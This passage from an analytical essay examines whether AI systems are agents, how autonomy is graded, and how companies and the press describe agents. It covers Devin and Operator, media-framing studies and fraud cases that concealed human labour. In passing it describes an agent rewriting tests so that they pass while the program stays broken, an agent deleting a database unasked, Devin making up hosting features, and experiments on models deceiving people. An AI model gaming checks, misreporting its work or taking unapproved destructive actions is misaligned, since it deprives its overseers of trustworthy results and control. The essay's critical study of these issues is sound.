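2. A language model depends on people to maintain it, gets its goals from outside, and runs when it receives a prompt.
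3. So a language model is not an autonomous agent.

Barandiaran and Almendros's model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to survive, whatever anyone else thinks. It also causes its own movement. They don't restrict agency to chemistry, since they think a person's habits can also form a self-maintaining identity. But they find nothing comparable in a language model, which is in no danger if it does its task badly.

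They admit that the tools, memory and planning methods that turn a language model into an AI agent help it partly meet the condition of being the source of its interactions, since it can write a plan, read it back and act on it. They still call such systems automata, because they define an automatic system as one that can carry out long sequences of operations without human help, and an autonomous system as one that also sets its own norms. An AI agent could have a very high degree of operational autonomy and still have no autonomy in their sense.

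Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them to look for it. Coding agents now routinely run tests, find that a repair has failed and try another, with no person involved. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the programmer wanted the tests to pass and that the agent has no stake in the result. That is a fair reply, but their argument would then depend almost entirely on their definition rather than on what the agent can do.

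Their opponents can therefore ask why an agent should have to maintain itself. On the computational view of the mind, which Barandiaran and Almendros discuss and reject, the important thing is to represent the world and draw inferences from the representation. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has done this. A language model can make the same inference, and having only read about rain makes little difference, because the person had also only read about it.

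van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for a threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. For them, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, the ways in which it can act, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not agents yet, but that a combination of existing designs might produce one.

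Engineers can approach this threshold much more easily than the bacterium's. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) write that most modern AI agents already have components for planning, memory and continual adaptation. Humans still specify most of these agents' final goals. It is debatable whether this is enough for anything to be up to the agents, but better products could change the answer. On Barandiaran and Almendros's view, better planning and longer unsupervised runs would not bring a product any closer to autonomous agency unless it also came to sustain itself and generate its own norms.

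### The case that goal-directed behaviour is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid many of these questions, which he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing assumes that it has beliefs and goals, works out what it ought to do given them, and predicts that it will do it. For example, a person playing against a chess program assumes that the program wants to win and will notice an undefended queen. The prediction is usually right, and it is far easier than tracing the program's calculations.

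One argument for calling an AI system an agent is that the term is reasonable if treating the system as goal-directed is the best practical way to predict it. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, nobody can list its steps beforehand, but the programmer can predict that it will open the relevant file and try something else if its first repair fails. On this view, "agent" is a useful description whether or not the system has an inner life.

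Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from economics. In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent without saying exactly how to do it, and the agent has different information and may have different incentives. This describes a user and an AI system as well as a homeowner and a builder. The comparison is useful because in both cases the principal cannot easily check whether the agent did the job acceptably, which is the usual difficulty with delegation.

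Chai and Railton add that agency comes in many forms and degrees. They list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a few of them. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, which distinguishes it from the dust blowing on the floor. An AI agent that buys a cinema ticket has more. The user chooses the goal, but the agent may decide to check reviews and consider the user's tastes before it pays.

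An obvious objection to calling a system an agent whenever we can predict its behavior by attributing goals to it is that too many things would qualify. One can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. The prediction succeeds because an engineer designed the thermostat to behave that way, so it may be better evidence of the engineer's goals than of the thermostat's. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly argue that an output does not count as an action just because a system produced it.

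Dennett's approach also depends on attributing the right goal. An agent told to make failing tests pass might rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. A user who assumed it wanted working software would not expect this, while one who assumed it wanted passing tests might. Describing a system as an agent can therefore give its user false confidence as well as useful predictions.

None of this refutes Chan and colleagues, who say explicitly that they are not writing about consciousness or moral agency.

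### "Agentic" without responsibility

Some writers are happy for engineers to call systems "agentic" but deny that this makes the systems responsible for anything. Kahl argues for this position as follows:

1. Responsibility requires a single, continuing source of judgement that is the author of its own standards.
2. AI agents can plan and optimise very effectively, but they do so by standards that others have given them.
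3. So "agentic" is an acceptable label for systems that carry out tasks autonomously, but they are not agents in the sense that matters for responsibility.

One can reach the same conclusion without accepting Kahl's account of judgement. Chan and colleagues note that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is plainly an agent, so recognising agency in a subordinate does not release the person in charge from responsibility. In the conference talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson starts from the idea that a society's moral agents assign responsibility to each other as peers. Bryson classes AI as the output of corporations, and says that corporations often use it to blur accountability but need not.

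Kahl's premise about authorship is open to doubt, because people often work by standards they did not write. A bank clerk follows the bank's rules and is still responsible for stealing from the till. Kahl might answer that the clerk can judge those rules and refuse to follow them. But AI agents sometimes refuse instructions too, and anyone who dismisses those refusals because training produced them has to explain why a clerk's upbringing is different. The employment comparison avoids this problem, but it has another weakness, which is that an AI agent cannot share the blame with its employer as an employee can.

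Even if no AI system is ever responsible for the harm it causes, there is the harder problem of deciding who is. Suppose a user makes a sensible request, the company deploying the agent has set ordinary permissions, the developer has tested it carefully, and the agent does something harmful that none of them expected. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Chan and colleagues cite work by Goetze, who holds that the human designers must be accountable no matter how autonomous the system is. This rule is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the agent not being responsible, because the user, the deploying company and the developer all remain candidates. Choosing among them requires asking who could have prevented the harm and who was being paid to take the risk.

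### Are warnings about autonomous AI a kind of marketing?

So far the people accused of exaggerating AI's independence have mostly been its sellers. Some critics extend the accusation to people who warn about it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology's promoters at their word and turns their promises into dangers. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a related argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, in which they treat predictions of AI doom and AI utopia as two versions of the same hype. The argument is roughly this:

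1. To warn that AI may escape human control is to imply that it is extraordinarily powerful.
2. AI companies benefit when investors, customers and governments believe this.
3. Talk of a future takeover also distracts people from harms that are happening now, such as the poor pay of the workers who label training data.
4. So these warnings help to promote AI, whatever their authors intend.

4S's *Autonomous systems and their attachments*, a description of a conference panel on the social study of technology, claims that tech billionaires like to discuss such risks "precisely because they sidestep the real politics of AI". Sanguinetti (2026), in *We're talking about AI all wrong*, complains that the usual stories present AI as an alien, autonomous force, and would prefer to describe it as a tool that humans guide. That description fits a chatbot reasonably well, but it could lead people to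 underestimate the autonomy of a product that works through the night with nobody watching.

A warning may be true even if it helps a company's sales. A carmaker advertises a car's top speed to sell it, but that speed also gives pedestrians a reason to worry. It isn't obvious that alarm helps the industry. Johnson and Verdicchio, themselves strong critics of talk about autonomous machines, feared that public alarm might impede AI research. Evidence is needed to settle whether warnings attract or deter investment, and whether they distract people from present harms.

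Showing that the evidence behind a warning is poor would be more damaging than showing who gains from it. Timaite and Castelle try to do this for experiments on whether language models deceive people. In some of these experiments, researchers tell the model that it wants to achieve something that involves deception, then report that the model was deceptive. Timaite and Castelle argue that such researchers have treated the model as an agent before the experiment begins. This is a good reason not to infer that the model had a motive of its own. It is a weaker reason to ignore the result, since a model that deceives people when given a suitable goal could be dangerous if anyone gives it one. The argument also does not apply to cases in which agents took harmful actions that nobody had suggested.

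Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) work at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they ask the industry not to build such agents, so their warning is hard to dismiss as an advertisement. They doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, because nobody knows them to have mental states. Their concern is autonomy, which they grade by how much of a program the model controls.

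Mitchell and colleagues describe a scale with five levels. At the first level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between routes that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to keep going. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They call this a fully autonomous agent and describe it as able to act beyond constraints set in advance.

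They argue that each level moves some control from people to the system, and that mistakes then spread further. At a low level, an inaccurate model picks the wrong tool. At a higher level one error leads to another, and at the top the results may fall outside any limit the developers thought to set. They see many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, and conclude that developers should build only systems over which people keep some control. As a precedent, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

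Mitchell and colleagues based this on product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, and considered how values such as privacy and accuracy would fare at each level. Their argument gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but they did not count accidents, so it can't show how steeply. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which agents become more helpful at every level because they need less guidance.

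A more serious difficulty is that an agent can write new code without being able to escape its limits. A coding agent on an isolated computer can write and run programs but do little damage, while an agent with a single tool can be far more dangerous if that tool makes bank transfers. Mitchell and colleagues raise the bank account example themselves, and reported in early 2025 that tech companies were holding back from agents that could make purchases on their own. Perplexity has since dropped that caution with its Comet browser. The risk therefore depends on what the agent has permission to affect as well as on its level. Human control is not always safer, either. Chai and Railton note that a driverless car must sometimes avoid a collision before it could consult anyone.

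These objections affect where the line should go, but not the main claim that an unsupervised system can do harm before anyone notices. Barandiaran and Almendros explain how calling AI an illusion could obscure this risk. Convincing people that chatbots are stupid machines would keep them from taking chatbots too seriously, but they may also conclude that they don't need to check what permissions an agent has.

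### Which claims can be true together

Luccioni co-wrote both the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the later one with LaCroix on how alarm about AI helps to promote it. The two papers are compatible, since one can object to vague alarm about "AI" and still warn that a particular type of product should not run unsupervised.

If an AI agent deletes a customer's database and the company apologises by saying the agent "got confused", several claims about the incident could be true at once. The agent had operational autonomy, because nobody approved the deletion. It may have had no reasons of its own, as Barandiaran and Almendros would insist, but its behaviour may still have been easiest to predict by treating it as goal-directed. The company chose to let it delete data without asking, and the apology draws attention away from that choice. A rival might even use the story to advertise how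 powerful agents have become.

Some of the disagreements are real, however. Timaite and Castelle hold that social relations ultimately make something an agent, while Barandiaran and Almendros hold that the organisation of the system itself does, and they cannot both be right. Johnson and Verdicchio disagree with Chan and colleagues about how far designers control what they build. That control probably varies between systems, and designers likely have less of it over a model that learned its behaviour than over a program written line by line.

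Timaite and Castelle's disagreement with those who speak of degrees of agency is partly about wording. If Chan and colleagues said "operational autonomy" wherever they mean that a system acts without a human in the loop, much of what Timaite and Castelle call nonsensical would become an ordinary, testable claim.

Calling a warning criti-hype contradicts it only if the critic also says that the system cannot do what the warning describes. Whether the system can do so has to be checked for each product. A warning about an agent's independence does spread the seller's exaggeration if the agent cannot act for ten minutes without a hidden worker correcting it. But if the agent can run all night with access to a company's payments, the warning is accurate, even if the seller welcomes it.

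## How companies and the press describe AI systems

Salvaggio observes in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026) that companies sell AI agents more as systems that build things than as systems that know things. A customer can easily check whether the software got built, but it is harder to see how much help the agent needed.

Companies disclose different things about the human help behind their AI products in different documents. They write launch posts to attract customers, documentation to help customers get results, and contracts to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

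### Devin, the "AI software engineer"

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a coding agent called Devin. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), called it "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". Wu also described it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could build alongside an engineer or "independently complete tasks for you to review". Even by this description, a person still had to check the agent's work.

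In the same post, Wu reported Devin's result on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source software. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues without help. The previous record was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that were given the exact files to edit. "Fully autonomous" was a fair description of how Devin ran during the test, but "software engineer" suggested a far higher success rate than about one in seven.

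*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, an account by early users, describes tasks that looked straightforward but took days rather than hours.

Users asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow it. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up Railway features. It had plenty of operational autonomy, but a person who knew when to stop and ask would have been more useful.

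Cognition has since been frank about such limits. *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, written in the style of an employee appraisal, rates the agent as senior at understanding a large program but junior at carrying out work. Cognition concedes that Devin cannot take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement, and that it usually does worse if people keep adding instructions after it has started. The company also reports that customers now merge 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which somebody normally reviews before merging), up from 34% a year earlier.

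Cognition's *Introducing Devin*, part of the product's documentation, still calls Devin "autonomous" but adds the rule of thumb that Devin can most likely do a task if the user could do it in three hours. Cognition's *When to Use Devin* advises customers to split up longer jobs and choose ones with clear criteria for success, such as a set of tests. Customers can also turn on a setting that lets Devin respond to review comments and failed tests "without you needing to be in the loop". Even then, someone has to define the task at the start and accept the work at the end, which makes the customer roughly an "approver" on Feng and colleagues' scale.

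Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), its contract for business customers, makes the customer responsible for deciding whether Devin's output needs human review. Cognition disclaims all liability for what happens if the customer accepts the output or fails to review it. The agreement defines "output" to include actions as well as code. A customer can read code before using it, but an action may take effect before anyone sees the log.

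Cognition also supplies Devin "as is" and does not promise that it is free of errors. Software companies commonly use such wording, so it is not an admission that Devin fails often. Cognition bars business customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about Devin. This is a bigger problem for anyone trying to judge the product, because these large customers know most about how much help Devin needs. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025), for customers who sign up online, does not list this restriction.

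### Operator and Dots

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. In the launch video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of agents, "You give them a task and they go off and do it" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*).

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) makes a similar promise of independent work, then lists many occasions on which the user has to step in. When Operator orders groceries, for example, it hands the browser back to the user to log in and to enter payment details, and it should ask for approval before it submits the order. The user also has to solve any CAPTCHA on the shop's website. OpenAI requires the user to watch closely on email and financial sites, and it trained Operator to decline some tasks, such as banking transactions.

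OpenAI disclosed all of this in the launch post and added that Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars. Anyone who read the whole post would have had a fairly accurate idea of the product, much more accurate than Altman's definition alone would have given them.

Operator stops and waits for the user, which limits how far it can go alone. A built-in stop like this reduces a product's operational autonomy. Cognition's contract instead requires customers to review Devin's work. If a customer doesn't, nothing in the contract stops Devin, and the customer bears the risk. A contractual duty to supervise therefore mainly affects who pays for mistakes.

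OpenAI has since added contractual duties for users. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, an update of 30 September 2026 requires users of OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots, to give them clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what they do. Under the update, users are also liable for transactions that Dots make for them. Monitoring takes up some of the time that an autonomous agent is supposed to save. If a user cannot realistically keep up with the agent, the duty to monitor it could also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

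### Names, verbs and interfaces

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines anthropomorphic design as deliberately giving artificial systems humanlike cues, such as names, voices, emotional language and first-person speech. Some of these cues are more misleading than others.

Companies make their broadest claims about AI products by giving them job titles. Cognition invites customers to "Hire Devin", and other companies sell "coworkers" or "digital employees". People expect an engineer to write code, notice when a request makes no sense, and take responsibility for the result. Devin writes code, but in the Railway case it did not detect that the request was impossible, and Cognition's contract makes the customer responsible for the result. "Teammate" is partly accurate, since engineers can mention Devin in a workplace chat and get progress reports there. But Cognition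 also writes of "fleets" of Devins, a term people don't use for colleagues.

A personal name also suggests a single, continuing individual. Cognition describes Devin as "model-independent", meaning that the company chooses which language model to use for each task. Devin may therefore repair a program on Monday using one model and document it on Tuesday using another. In such a product's output, "I" refers to the brand and the software around the model as much as to any particular model.

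Some verbs describe AI products more accurately than others. "Devin runs the tests" is true in the ordinary sense, but "learns" needs more explanation. Wu wrote at the launch that Devin could "learn over time", but Cognition's documentation advises customers to add or approve entries in a feature called Knowledge so that Devin remembers what it learned in earlier sessions. Some of the learning therefore consists of a person approving notes. OpenAI was more careful when it put "see" in quotation marks and explained that Operator works from screenshots.

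Verbs such as "decides", "thinks" and "refuses" can hide the people who made a choice. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, a piece of press criticism, complains that headlines in which ChatGPT "refuses" something let OpenAI avoid explaining its content rules. This objection is good when a company's rule caused the refusal, but if an agent deletes a file that nobody told it to delete, it would be wrong to write that the company deleted it. "The agent deleted the file, which the company had allowed it to do" is clumsy but accurate, and it includes both the agent and the company.

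Interfaces add further cues. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) points out that chatbots borrow the layout of messaging apps, in which two people take turns. In January 2026 ChatGPT greeted users with "Where should we begin?", as if the user and the software were partners. Claude's notice that it is an AI and can make mistakes appeared below the text box, in the smallest type on the screen.

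So and colleagues also object to artificial "thinking" delays, and to blinking dots and spinners that present computation as reflection. A delay that a company adds only for effect would be hard to defend. But they accept that some of the waiting is real, because they propose filling "natural loading pauses" with animations that explain how the model works. Their paper is a design proposal, and they did not test whether these animations would give users a more accurate idea of the system.

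Many products now show a running account of the model's reasoning while it works, which can help users spot mistakes early. But the model generates this account, and it may not be a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. A log of actions is better evidence of what the agent did, though it doesn't explain why. Devin's users, for example, can watch each command and its output.

### What a demonstration can prove

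A video of Devin fixing a bug in an open-source library had over 30 million views by January 2026, according to Contrary Research. Wu's launch post included several more videos, including one about a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork.

A demonstration can be entirely genuine and still mislead. Suppose a company has an agent that succeeds at 13.86% of tasks, as Devin did on SWE-bench, and tries it on 20 tasks of similar difficulty. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

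1 − 0.8614^20 ≈ 0.95

In 20 attempts, the company would almost certainly get a success to film, even without hidden human help, and viewers would learn nothing about the other 19. Cognition may not have chosen its videos this way, but viewers cannot tell from the videos, so the benchmark score was more informative than any of them. Editing can also remove long waits and moments when a person helped, so an uncut recording with a full log would be much better evidence of autonomy.

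Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) notes that all of OpenAI's demonstrations involved tasks that are already easy to do without an agent. A demonstration of ordering groceries shows that an agent can operate a website, but not that delegating the task is worth the effort.

### Wages, investors and agent washing

A company that sells its programming tool as an "engineer" can compare its price with a salary instead of competing with the price of other tools. Cognition made this comparison explicit in June 2026, when Wu announced a guarantee for large customers in *AI should earn its keep* (2026).

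Under Cognition's guarantee for Devin, an AI agent reviews each completed session, judges whether the result was useful, and estimates how long a human engineer would have taken to produce it. Cognition checked its estimates against those of its customers' engineers. Sessions that end in unmerged pull requests do not count. Cognition converts the useful hours into money at a standard rate and, if the total is less than the customer spent, gives credits of up to $10 million. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a customer who spent $1 million would need 10,000 useful hours to break even.

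This promise is far easier to test than "tireless teammate", and Cognition would be unwise to make it if it expected Devin to do little. But Wu does not mention any deduction for the hours that a customer's staff spend instructing Devin and checking its work, so the total does not show how much Devin does without people. Wu writes that Cognition's own employees also work inside customers' teams, identify suitable projects and program alongside the customers' engineers. He openly presents this help as a reason to buy, but some of the hours credited to Devin probably depend on it.

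Investors have reason to care about the comparison with wages, because replacing some of an engineer's work could be worth much more than selling the engineer another tool. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* reports that Cognition was valued at $26 billion and had annualized revenue of $492 million. By September 2026, according to Turing Post, its valuation was $48 billion and its annualized revenue was $1 billion. Both valuations were around 50 times annualized revenue, so investors evidently expected a lot of growth. Sales that double in a few months would attract investors to almost any product, so the valuations don't show that Devin's human name and job title attracted them.

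Cognition also reported that Devin wrote 89% of the company's own code in May 2026, up from 13% in December 2025. This suggests that its engineers rely heavily on the product, but the figure does not show how much of that code they planned, corrected or sent back.

Demand for agents also gives companies a reason to use the word for products that are not agents. In June 2025 the consultancy Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did, and called the relabelling of chatbots and older automation software "agent washing". The estimate depends on how much a product has to do before Gartner counts it as an agent. A renamed chatbot that can only answer questions would be a clear case of agent washing. Devin is not an example, because it chooses actions, carries them out with tools and responds to the results.

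### How journalists describe language models

Journalists can repeat a company's description or distance themselves from it. Outlook Business' headline, *Cognition AI Launches Devin, World's First AI Software Engineer*, repeats the company's slogan as fact, although the article attributes Devin's abilities to the company. Freethink's headline, *Startup unveils "world's first" complete AI software engineer*, at least puts "world's first" in quotation marks.

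For a broader picture, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, analysed 18,032 English-language articles about AI. Fifteen outlets in Europe, Asia and North America had published them between 2022 and 2024. The researchers narrowed the collection in stages:

| Articles | Number | Share of articles about language models |
|---|---|---|
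| About AI | 18,032 | – |
| Mainly about language models | 1,631 | 100% |
| Present the model as an agent | 742 | 45.5% |
| Also attribute mental abilities to it | 144 | 8.8% |

Nguyen and Wischnewski got these figures by using software to find 2,188 sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject, then coding them by hand with the help of a dictionary of words that people use about minds. Agreement between coders was 0.76 for agency and 0.78 for mental abilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good enough to support the general pattern, though some sentences were evidently hard to classify.

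Only 6.19% of the sentences with a language model as their subject contained a negation that denied it agency. The other 94% did not necessarily endorse the idea that models have agency, because most sentences about ChatGPT give a journalist no occasion to deny anything, and a writer can express doubt in the next sentence or by quoting a sceptic. The 6.19% is a share of sentences and the 45.5% is a share of articles, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

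The 45.5% figure is also less alarming than it may look, because it includes wording that may be accurate, such as a statement that a chatbot wrote a speech. Wording that attributes thought or understanding is closer to what critics object to, and it appeared in fewer than one in eleven articles about language models. Some journalists who used it were repeating the industry's story, some were using a convenient shorthand, and some were attacking the product, as when they called chatbots "bullshitters".

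A survey of 2,040 people, cited by So and colleagues, found that people judge whether something has a mind mainly by its agency and its capacity for experience. Among the articles they studied, Nguyen and Wischnewski found none that attributed emotions or other experiences to language models. The use of mental language differed between outlets, but not significantly between regions. *The New York Times*, *The Straits Times* and the news agency AFP used more than their share of it.

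The collection ends in 2024, and ChatGPT appears in 82.5% of its articles about language models. The collection provides good evidence of how journalists wrote about chatbots, but little evidence of how they now write about agents that work for hours.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) also found a generally cautious tone in three high-profile American dailies, though coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) found less caution in 365 articles about medical AI from 1980 to 2019, which tended to present the systems as outperforming human experts.

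Leaving things out may mislead readers more than humanlike verbs do. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21,773 items about language models in health, including news articles, research press releases, and content from YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was mostly positive and became more so over two years. Few items explained that a language model generates new text instead of looking up existing information. Without that explanation, an audience may not understand why a chatbot makes things up, even if the description avoids humanlike words. TikTok and Reddit users varied more in how humanlike they made the models sound, and paid little attention to risks.

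### The same words in business research

Management researchers have also adopted the vocabulary. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies agency theory, the principal-agent theory Chan and colleagues also use, to what it calls "agentic" AI. Its central idea is "delegation fidelity". It also proposes an index of how well users design the tasks they delegate, which later studies could test.

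The industry's word "agentic" resembles the language of agency theory, in which agents usually have interests of their own. But software can be called agentic without anyone showing that it has interests, so a researcher who applies the theory to it may assume that it does without noticing. Researchers can avoid this assumption by measuring only how closely the result matches the request.

### What readers make of it

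Counting how often words like "thinks" appear doesn't show whether readers take them literally. Someone who reads that ChatGPT "thinks" may take it no more literally than a complaint that a car doesn't want to start. An engineer who has used Devin for a month will probably discount the word "teammate", while an investor who has only seen the video may not. Readers can also influence journalists, who may write "thinks" because their readers already talk that way. Only an experiment can show whether calling a product an "AI employee" changes what people expect of it.

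## Products sold as autonomous that relied on hidden human work

In the early 1770s the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen began exhibiting a robed mechanical figure, later known as the Mechanical Turk, that seemed to play chess by itself. A person hiding beneath the chessboard controlled the figure by candlelight, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. Von Kempelen would open the machine to let spectators see the clockwork, which was only for show, and the figure would then play a full game. Many people suspected a hidden operator, but nobody proved it in public before a fire destroyed the machine in 1854.

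Modern products are harder to judge because most of them contain some working software. Judging one requires finding out whether a person was involved, what that person did, how often, and who knew about it.

### Nate

The shopping app Nate promised to let people "skip the checkout". To buy shoes, a user would tap "buy" once, and the app would pick the size, fill in billing and delivery details and confirm the order. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Nate's founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed these purchases without human intervention, except in certain "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million.

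Prosecutors allege that Nate's app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made them by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and called the data a trade secret. CBS News reports that when a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate allegedly set up a new call centre in Romania.

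That autumn Saniger also had engineers build bots to make some purchases, after telling people that Nate did not use them. A bot that fills in a form automates the purchase, even if it may not count as AI. The alleged lie about bots was therefore about the kind of technology Nate used, while the alleged lie about the contractors was about whether a machine did the job at all.

In 2022, about three years before the charges, the news site The Information reported that Nate used human labour instead of AI, according to Fortune (2025). MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was free to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond. A court has to decide whether the allegations are true.

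### Presto's drive-through orders

More is known about Presto Automation because the US Securities and Exchange Commission published detailed findings. Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the system eliminated human order taking.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) reports that the first version of Presto's own technology could not process any order without a human worker. Software converted the driver's speech to text, a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the driver. In June 2023 Presto began testing a version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

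Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed by somebody in the Philippines still qualified as non-intervention. In December 2023 Presto put the average rate for its own technology at 85%. At an average restaurant with the first version, the staff would have stayed out of about 85 orders in 100, while workers abroad entered all 100. A restaurant owner who wants to save on wages may care mainly about how often the staff step in, but an investor trying to work out what each order costs Presto needs to know how many orders the workers abroad enter.

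In October 2022 a Presto executive advised colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers because the term implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another executive objected that the company was giving investors its accuracy figures without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Until September 2022, all of Presto's units in restaurants ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. The SEC found that Presto did not know in detail how much human help Hi Auto's system needed, and so had no adequate basis for claiming that it needed none. A company that buys its AI from a supplier can make a false claim about autonomy simply because it never asked how much human help the system needs.

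Presto disclosed its off-site workers in October 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, and said that they kept orders accurate. Gizmodo noticed that the company's marketing had also changed, from claiming that orders were taken "without any human intervention" to claiming that they were taken "without any restaurant staff intervention". In January 2025 Presto accepted an order to stop violating securities law, without admitting or denying the findings. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, describes the settlement as non-monetary, and the SEC took the company's poor finances into account. The SEC relied partly on a rule that a company can break through negligence, so the order does not establish that Presto intended to deceive anyone.

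### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take what they want from a shop and leave, then bills them. The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India had at one point trained the AI model and manually reviewed some sales. According to Scientific American, an anonymous source who had worked on the technology said there were up to 700 human reviews for every 1,000 transactions.

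In a statement quoted in *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Amazon denied reports that Just Walk Out relied on people watching from afar and said that staff labelled shopping data to improve the underlying models. A spokesperson acknowledged that employees also checked "a small minority" of visits when the system could not tell what a shopper had taken, according to Entrepreneur. Amazon told Scientific American that "far fewer" people annotated the data than the reports suggested, but would not give a number.

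The product operates less autonomously when workers check what a shopper took so that Amazon can send the bill. Labelling old video to train the next model is part of making the product rather than running it. A single check could serve both purposes if Amazon also used the worker's answer as training data, and a worker might then describe the task as review while Amazon described it as annotation.

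The reported 700 reviews per 1,000 transactions may have covered fewer than 70% of shoppers, because a large basket could need several reviews. If the baskets that needed checking took three reviews each, 700 reviews would cover about 233 shoppers, or 23%. Amazon could resolve most of the dispute by publishing the share of bills that depended on a person's decision.

In 2024 Amazon withdrew Just Walk Out from its American Fresh supermarkets and replaced it with trolleys that let customers scan their own shopping. In January 2026 it announced that it would close its Go and Fresh shops. Amazon reported that more than 360 locations run by other businesses were using Just Walk Out by then. The closures are poor evidence that the technology was fake, since shops fail for many reasons. The sales to other businesses suggest that they find the system useful, but not that it works without reviewers.

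### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

When the British start-up Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, several news outlets reported that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. The Financial Times traced the viral claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no history of reporting. The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the story, then interviewed former employees and corrected it. In its article *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, the former employees describe a real code generator, part of the Natasha product family, that about 15 engineers had built using the language models GPT and Claude.

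Builder.ai used between 500 and 1,000 human programmers, employed by outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere, to build apps for its customers with the help of Natasha and other company software. The company openly mentioned these workers in its 2021 advertising, which promised, in Natasha's voice, to build apps together with "my network of geeks".

The Pragmatic Engineer also argues that the alleged trick would have made no sense by 2024. A person writing code from scratch might take 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request, and no customer would mistake that for software. If the company demanded answers within three minutes, its programmers would use a language model, and connecting the customer directly to the model would be cheaper. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would plan such a scheme in 2024, but the argument is weaker for 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

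The engineers' testimony is better evidence, though they had a reason to defend their work because they feared the story would hurt their careers. It shows that the code generator existed but not how much of a typical customer's app it wrote, so Builder.ai could still have exaggerated that amount.

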